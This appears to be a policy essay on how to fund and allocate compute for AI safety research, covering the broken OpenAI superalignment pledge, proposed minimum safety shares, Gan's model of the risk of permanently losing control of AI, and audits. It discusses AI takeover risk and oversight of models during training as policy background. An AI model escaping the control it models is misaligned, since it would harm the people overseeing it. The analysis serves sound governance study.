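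Mathematics gives a rough idea of what careful checking costs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation promised $15 million in money and resources for mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI alone had published 719 manuscripts, after withdrawing three. Spending the whole sum on checking those would provide about $21,000 per manuscript, enough for 139 hours of a mathematician's time at $150 an hour. Checking alignment research may take longer and give a less certain verdict, because alignment researchers often have no agreed standard comparable to mathematical proof.

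Some people conclude that the biggest sums should go elsewhere. The Counterfactual argues that media campaigns and political organizations could spend billions of dollars at once, and that without legislation developers are free to ignore what safety researchers discover. The second point applies to compute grants in particular, because outside groups could do the work of 424 researchers without affecting a developer's models if the developer never used the results. Proponents of large grants recognize this and suggest that successful groups help developers adopt their methods, or even join a developer.

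### Depending on the developers

Outside groups also depend on developers for access to the agents themselves. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, and in the meantime offered them to a limited set of partners for defense against cyberattacks. Amodei presents the delay as a costly safety measure, and it may well have been one, but it also left most outside safety researchers with weaker models for about four months.

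Running more copies can make up for some of that difference. If the unreleased model scored five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the earlier formula for trading quality against quantity implies that outsiders would need about 2 to 4.5 times as many agents to match it. But they still couldn't study the unreleased model's behavior. Developers also restrict what their released models will do. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block a good deal of legitimate biology, so they could also hinder a group that tests for biological risks.

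Safety groups that buy tokens also give money to the companies they are trying to keep up with. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 36 cents on research and other internal compute for each dollar of revenue. If it did the same with $100 million from safety groups, about $34 million would go to internal compute outside safety. The real effect is probably smaller while compute is short, because Anthropic can already sell all its capacity. Safety groups would mostly replace other customers, so their money would add little to capabilities research. Groups that rent chips and run openly available models avoid this problem, but usually get weaker agents.

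Many of the donors are also tied to developers. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies. A donor with a large stake in a developer might hesitate to pay for research that could lead regulators to restrict that developer. The money could also arrive late, since OpenAI has said it won't go public in 2026.

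One advantage of an offset linked to share prices is that donors have more to give to safety when investors are enthusiastic about AI, which is also when developers can raise more money for capabilities research. Both amounts would shrink if the enthusiasm ended. Donors who wanted to preserve safety's share could therefore give a fixed fraction of their holdings each year. But a developer can raise money and start using it within months, while a donor may have to wait until it can sell its shares and then find groups to fund.

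Not all safety funding depends on AI shares. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, made most of their fortune from Facebook and the software company Asana. Forbes India's *Change agents* put their Anthropic stake at about $500 million in November 2025, compared with about $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and their foundation. They had already moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies more on AI wealth, since its funder, Jaan Tallinn, is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, puts the fund's 2026 round at $20 million to $40 million. Tallinn's priorities for that money include speed limits on training runs and a global off switch for AI, either of which could lower the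 value of his shares.

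## Reserving part of a developer's compute for safety

Outside donors can pay for safety research, but developers own far more compute than donors can buy. A developer could reserve part of its own compute for safety, because it promised to or because a law required it.

Under the earlier rule for shares, a developer with 1,000 researchers, 150 of them in safety, would have to give safety 15% of its AI labor to prevent a tilt toward capabilities. Most proposals would give safety more, since they are meant to increase safety research and not just preserve its share.

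### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. A new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to do the work. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the pledge. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's compute never came close to the promised 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary from daily.dev. OpenAI has since described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, which would let it count other teams' work.

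The pledge was also vague. Quartz reports that one person told Fortune OpenAI never clarified whether it meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". Either way, the amount was based on the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. The table assumes that OpenAI's compute doubled every year.

| Year | Total compute (first year = 1) | Safety share if 20% each year | Safety share if 5% a year |
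|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 8 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

A share of 1% to 2% in the first year would have been less than an even schedule required on both readings. But by the fourth year, OpenAI could have satisfied the narrower reading with less than 1% of its compute. Later proposals avoid this problem by basing the share on the developer's compute at the time.

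### From promises to minimum shares

In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries, so the share isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's pledge. If Anthropic applied the one-third rule to its research compute, safety would get about 22% of all its compute, compared with roughly 4% in July 2026.

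*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 paper by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could require each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, including training new models. The paper's three other options are a temporary pause, a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research, and a limit on the monthly risk that outside assessors think a developer creates.

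These minimums would shift most research labor from capabilities to safety. Suppose the developer with 1,000 researchers uses 5% of its compute for safety and 50% for capabilities, and that its AI labor is proportional to compute. If its AI labor equals that of 4,000 researchers, 364 of those are for safety, and safety has about 10% of all research labor, human and AI. Under the minimums, total AI labor would fall to the equivalent of about 2,180 researchers because research would get less compute, but safety's part would rise to 1,820. Safety's share of all research labor would then be 62%, even if none of the people changed jobs.

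The AI Futures Project would start by requiring companies to spend about 5% of their compute on safety, a share small enough to do little harm if they spent it all on capabilities instead. It would raise the minimum as regulators learned how to run the system. The group is confident that strict limits would be good once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to impose strict limits now.

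Dean and Larsen focus on limiting capabilities research. In their hypothetical example of a developer, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, but most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Research that doesn't advance capabilities, including safety research, rises only from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI research by about a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to prepare a longer-lasting policy.

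Other proposals would take effect only after a trigger. One is the Institute for Progress's plan, described earlier, to steer resources away from the riskiest automated research. IFP thinks capabilities could still improve much faster under the plan than they do today. It has not yet set the threshold that would trigger the plan, and it doesn't say what share of resources should go to safety. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the plan by Fist, Khan and colleagues, would also let companies decide how much to disclose about their progress toward automated research. The government might therefore not know when a company had passed the threshold.

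*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a short forum post, proposes a more specific version in which developers would commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. The post gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. It estimates that five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks AI can complete, so the trigger is about seven doublings away. At the earlier rate of one doubling every four to seven months, developers would reach it in roughly two and a half to four years.

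The trigger would come late. The post cites an estimate that AI better than the top human experts would score about 210, only one doubling after the trigger. ptd admits that the proposal is not enough, but defends it as a step that companies might accept and that would set a precedent for stricter rules.

### Gan's model of the choice

More compute for safety has to come from customers or from capabilities research. In the preprint *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out which source leaves customers better off for the same reduction in risk. Gan models one developer and a regulator that controls how the developer divides its compute.

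The model covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms the top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the developer's compute doubles every six months. Capabilities research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

The pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. It also rises as models improve, so that by the end the same compute produces research ten times as fast. Halving the share for capabilities research, from 50% to 25%, cuts the pace to 1/√2, or about 71%, of what it would have been. If compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every 12, and the research capacity that a developer has accumulated by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed the developer finishes when this reaches 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. At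 the slower pace it finishes when

2^(t/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √2

which gives t = 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Without any growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan divides it into two parts. State risk comes from having a capable model in use, and it adds up for every month the model is used. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, and it depends on how much capabilities improve, however long that takes. Slower progress therefore adds state risk but leaves step risk unchanged. Safety knowledge lowers both:

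danger per month = (state risk + step risk) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Each month S grows by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety. Half of the learning at a 5% share needs no reserved compute, because a developer also learns from things like studying the models it has already released. Doubling the safety share to 10% multiplies the term in brackets by 1.21, so the developer learns only about a fifth faster. At 14.77% it learns 36% faster.

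The regulator wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe under two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. In the model, that value rises with the square root of the compute customers get. The regulator can therefore cut the customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2% and raise the safety share from 5% to 14.77%, while leaving the share for capabilities research unchanged.

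The schedules in the last two rows of the table cost customers as much as the constant 14.77% share, but give safety more compute at the start and less later.

| How the developer divides its compute | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant safety share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
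| Twelve stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

Early safety work is worth more in the model because the knowledge lowers all later danger. It also takes less away from customers, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to about 14%. In both cases, the plan removes a little under half of the total danger that would build up over the period.

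### Who should pay

Gan compares the two sources of compute by starting from the constant plan, with 14.77% for safety, and moving one more percentage point to safety. If the point comes from customers, every new capability arrives on time. If it comes from capabilities research, the developer finishes about three days later, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives. The model's total danger then falls by 25% more than if the point had come from customers.

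But the delay also hurts customers, who get better models later and wait longer for the compute that capabilities research frees up when it finishes. How much they lose depends on how much of that compute they could use. The table gives the loss in the model's own units of customer value.

| Source of one more point for safety | Cost to customers | Danger removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
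| Capabilities research, if customers could use all the freed compute | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capabilities research, if they could use none of it | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the safety compute from customers is as good as taking it from capabilities research when customers could use 63.5% of all compute after the period ends. If customers could use more than that, delay loses a lot of value, so the compute should come from them. If they could use less, some should also come from capabilities research.

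The 63.5% threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If the regulator lets customers lose about 30% of their value instead of 11.5%, capabilities research becomes the better source of compute even when customers could use all the freed compute. The same happens if capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute. The result also depends on how quickly extra compute loses value to customers, which is a choice about how to value the service. One reasonable choice implies that the compute should always come from customers, while another implies that it should always come from capabilities research.

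Gan applies the 64% figure to Anthropic. At least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so the model suggests that capabilities research should pay. But the 73% includes free users and safety research. Subtracting these using the earlier estimates leaves about 62%, just below 64%, and some of that goes to ordinary office use.

A direct calculation supports the same conclusion more strongly. Raising Anthropic's safety share from about 4% of all compute to 15% would require 11 percentage points from other uses. Paying customers use only about 27%, so taking the points from them would remove 40% of their compute and could cost Anthropic up to 40% of its revenue. Taking them from capabilities research would cut its share from 62% to 51% and, by the square-root rule, slow that research by about 9%.

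### What the results assume

Gan's percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example", together with a guess that careful regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to produce that result. The value of extra safety compute in the model therefore depends on a guess about a different policy. If Gan had assumed that the pause lowers the risk only to 50%, the best plan paid for by customers would lower it to 58% instead of 51%. If he had assumed 30%, the best plan would lower it to 43%.

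The main results also assume that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, perhaps because AI systems that people still control can then help align their successors. In a version where the danger continues, the probability of catastrophe stays above 99% even with the larger safety share. The extra compute may still be useful, but the favorable results depend on an end to the danger that the model doesn't explain.

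Another assumption, which matters more for whether AI assistance favors capabilities, is that better models speed up only capabilities research. In the main version, they make it ten times as productive over the 18 months and leave the productivity of safety research unchanged. Safety knowledge also grows with safety's share of compute, so a developer learns no more from using 5% of a large stock of chips than from using 5% of a small one. If AI could speed up safety research too, there would be a reason to save some of the safety compute for later, when the developer's agents are more capable. Gan finds that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period before this could outweigh the reasons for starting early.

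The AI Futures Project does expect AI to help with alignment, and reaches the opposite view about timing. It criticizes its own minimum shares because a fixed percentage adds most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak. It prefers to have that time near the end, when the risk is higher and AI can do more of the safety work. The best schedule for a reserve therefore depends on when agents become useful for safety research, which nobody knows.

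### Safety work that also improves capabilities

A minimum safety share gives a developer a reason to relabel its research. In the earlier example, 6% of a developer's research compute went to pure safety projects and 14% to projects that served both safety and capabilities. If the minimum were 20% of research compute, that developer could meet it by labeling both groups as safety research, without reallocating any compute.

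Classifying projects is easier for a limit on capabilities than for a safety minimum. Westover and Sheffield think that no perfect definition is possible and would rather count too much work as capabilities than too little (*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026). They point out that counting everything a company does as capabilities research would be simple and hard to cheat. Their definition leaves out some narrow safety work, so that companies can use the rest of their compute for it. Under a safety minimum, however, this caution gives companies less reason to do useful work near the boundary, because they get no credit for it.

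The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the classification problem by proposing that companies publish all code and results from their safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals how a model is built. A company could still use the compute to improve capabilities, but only its own compute would be used up, and its competitors would get the same benefit. An auditor would mainly have to check that the work had been published, which is much easier than judging what it was for. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety groups.

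The most useful safety experiments may need a company's newest models and training code, and the company won't use them if publishing the results would reveal its methods to rivals. Stricter publication rules make cheating less attractive, but they may also push safety teams toward less relevant experiments. Publication also doesn't ensure that the research is good, since a company could meet the minimum by publishing thousands of repetitive tests.

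A company might do this because it had too few people to direct the work. A quarter of Anthropic's compute would be worth about $4.5 billion a year at the rate of early 2026. With 320 safety researchers, as guessed earlier, that would be $14 million of compute each, enough for over 600,000 agent-hours a year. Checking each hour for only three minutes would take 15 full-time people per researcher. Large experiments would use some of the compute without adding as much to check. But a sudden 25% minimum would probably pay for a lot of work that nobody had time to read, while a gradual increase would give companies time to hire.

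Some safety research advances capabilities even when everyone is honest about it. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would speed up capabilities as much as spending another 5% directly on capabilities, or a fifth as much per unit of compute.

This makes the source of the compute more important. If safety compute comes from capabilities research, capabilities still lose four fifths of a point for each point moved, but if it comes from compute that serves customers, capabilities research gets faster. In Gan's example, moving 9.77 points from customers to safety would help capabilities as much as about two extra points of direct research, and the period would end about a week early. If most of the safety compute went to projects that helped capabilities as much as direct research does, the period would end about a month early.

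Gan also studies a regulator that has to choose a fixed share before it knows how safety research works. In ten versions of the model where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, a fixed share raises the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points compared with a fully informed regulator's best choice. If the regulator doesn't know whether safety work advances capabilities, the increase can reach 5.9 points at the main budget. If safety work does advance capabilities, the same share delays the developer less than expected and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would have set a larger share.

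A regulator could therefore set a minimum share before it knows much about safety research, as long as it can later measure how much the safety projects help capabilities. The AI Futures Project would have outside auditors estimate that help as an alternative to publication, and adjust the minimum to match. The auditors would have to predict what a company could gain from an idea it had not yet used, which is probably the hardest judgment in any of the proposals.

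### Rivals that do not follow

A developer that takes compute for safety from its own capabilities research may fall behind rivals that don't. Taking it from customers avoids this delay but gives rivals the revenue, which they can spend on chips. A legal minimum for all American developers would remove most of this problem within the United States.

Chinese developers would still be free to continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. In *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely.

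If these estimates are right, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A company that gives up a large share of its chips therefore falls behind less than the size of that share suggests, especially against rivals that are short of chips. The argument that Chinese companies would also slow down assumes that they wouldn't find good methods on their own once they had less to copy. In Gan's model, halving capabilities research causes a 4.1-month delay, which is shorter than the lead, but the one-year delay Dean and Larsen estimate for a 15% cap would use up most or all of it.

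The effect on rivals is also a reason to be careful about publication. American companies might lose little by publishing only safety research. If they had to publish all their research, which the AI Futures Project recommends only as part of an international agreement, Chinese developers could use it immediately. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so rushing ahead could give China a stronger model to steal.

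Gan represents all of this with the 12-month limit on delay. The model includes no rivals that respond to the developer's actions, so it can't show whether other companies would speed up, slow down or copy the safety work.

### Checking the shares

A government can enforce a compute share only if someone outside the company can check it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on regular audited reports of how companies use their compute. Even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a ban on using the newest model for research, fails if a company can break it on unmonitored chips.

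Companies could also hide capabilities research in the share of compute reserved for customers. An outside firm could rent a developer's models, use them to produce training data and sell the data back to the developer. That compute would count as customer use even though it advanced capabilities. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It thinks whistleblower protection and heavy penalties might be enough to enforce the compute shares, but would prefer auditors who work inside the companies with the same access as trusted employees.

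Auditors can check a large minimum more reliably than a small one. With the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for, a company that reports using 25% of its compute for safety might use only 19%, but one that reports 5% might use none. The small minimum that the AI Futures Project would start with can therefore work only if the published research shows where the compute went.

To deter false reports, Dean and Larsen would have companies include the figures first in the safety documents that California's law on frontier AI requires, and later in financial disclosures, where executives can be liable for false statements. Dean and Larsen expect this to make chief executives check their own companies more carefully. Companies would still be tempted to count borderline work as safety work, which they can do without anyone clearly lying.

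The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, includes some of the oversight that such audits would need. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), it encourages companies to monitor their models during training, have an internal team make sure the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent committee oversee the results. The agreement is voluntary, and President Trump opposes binding AI regulation.

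As Gan points out, the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research or address whether that compute should be taken from customers or from capabilities research. The auditors will examine whether a company's controls on its models work, which they can do without knowing how the company divides its chips. They could also check that division, but the companies would first have to agree on a minimum share for safety research and on which research counts toward it.
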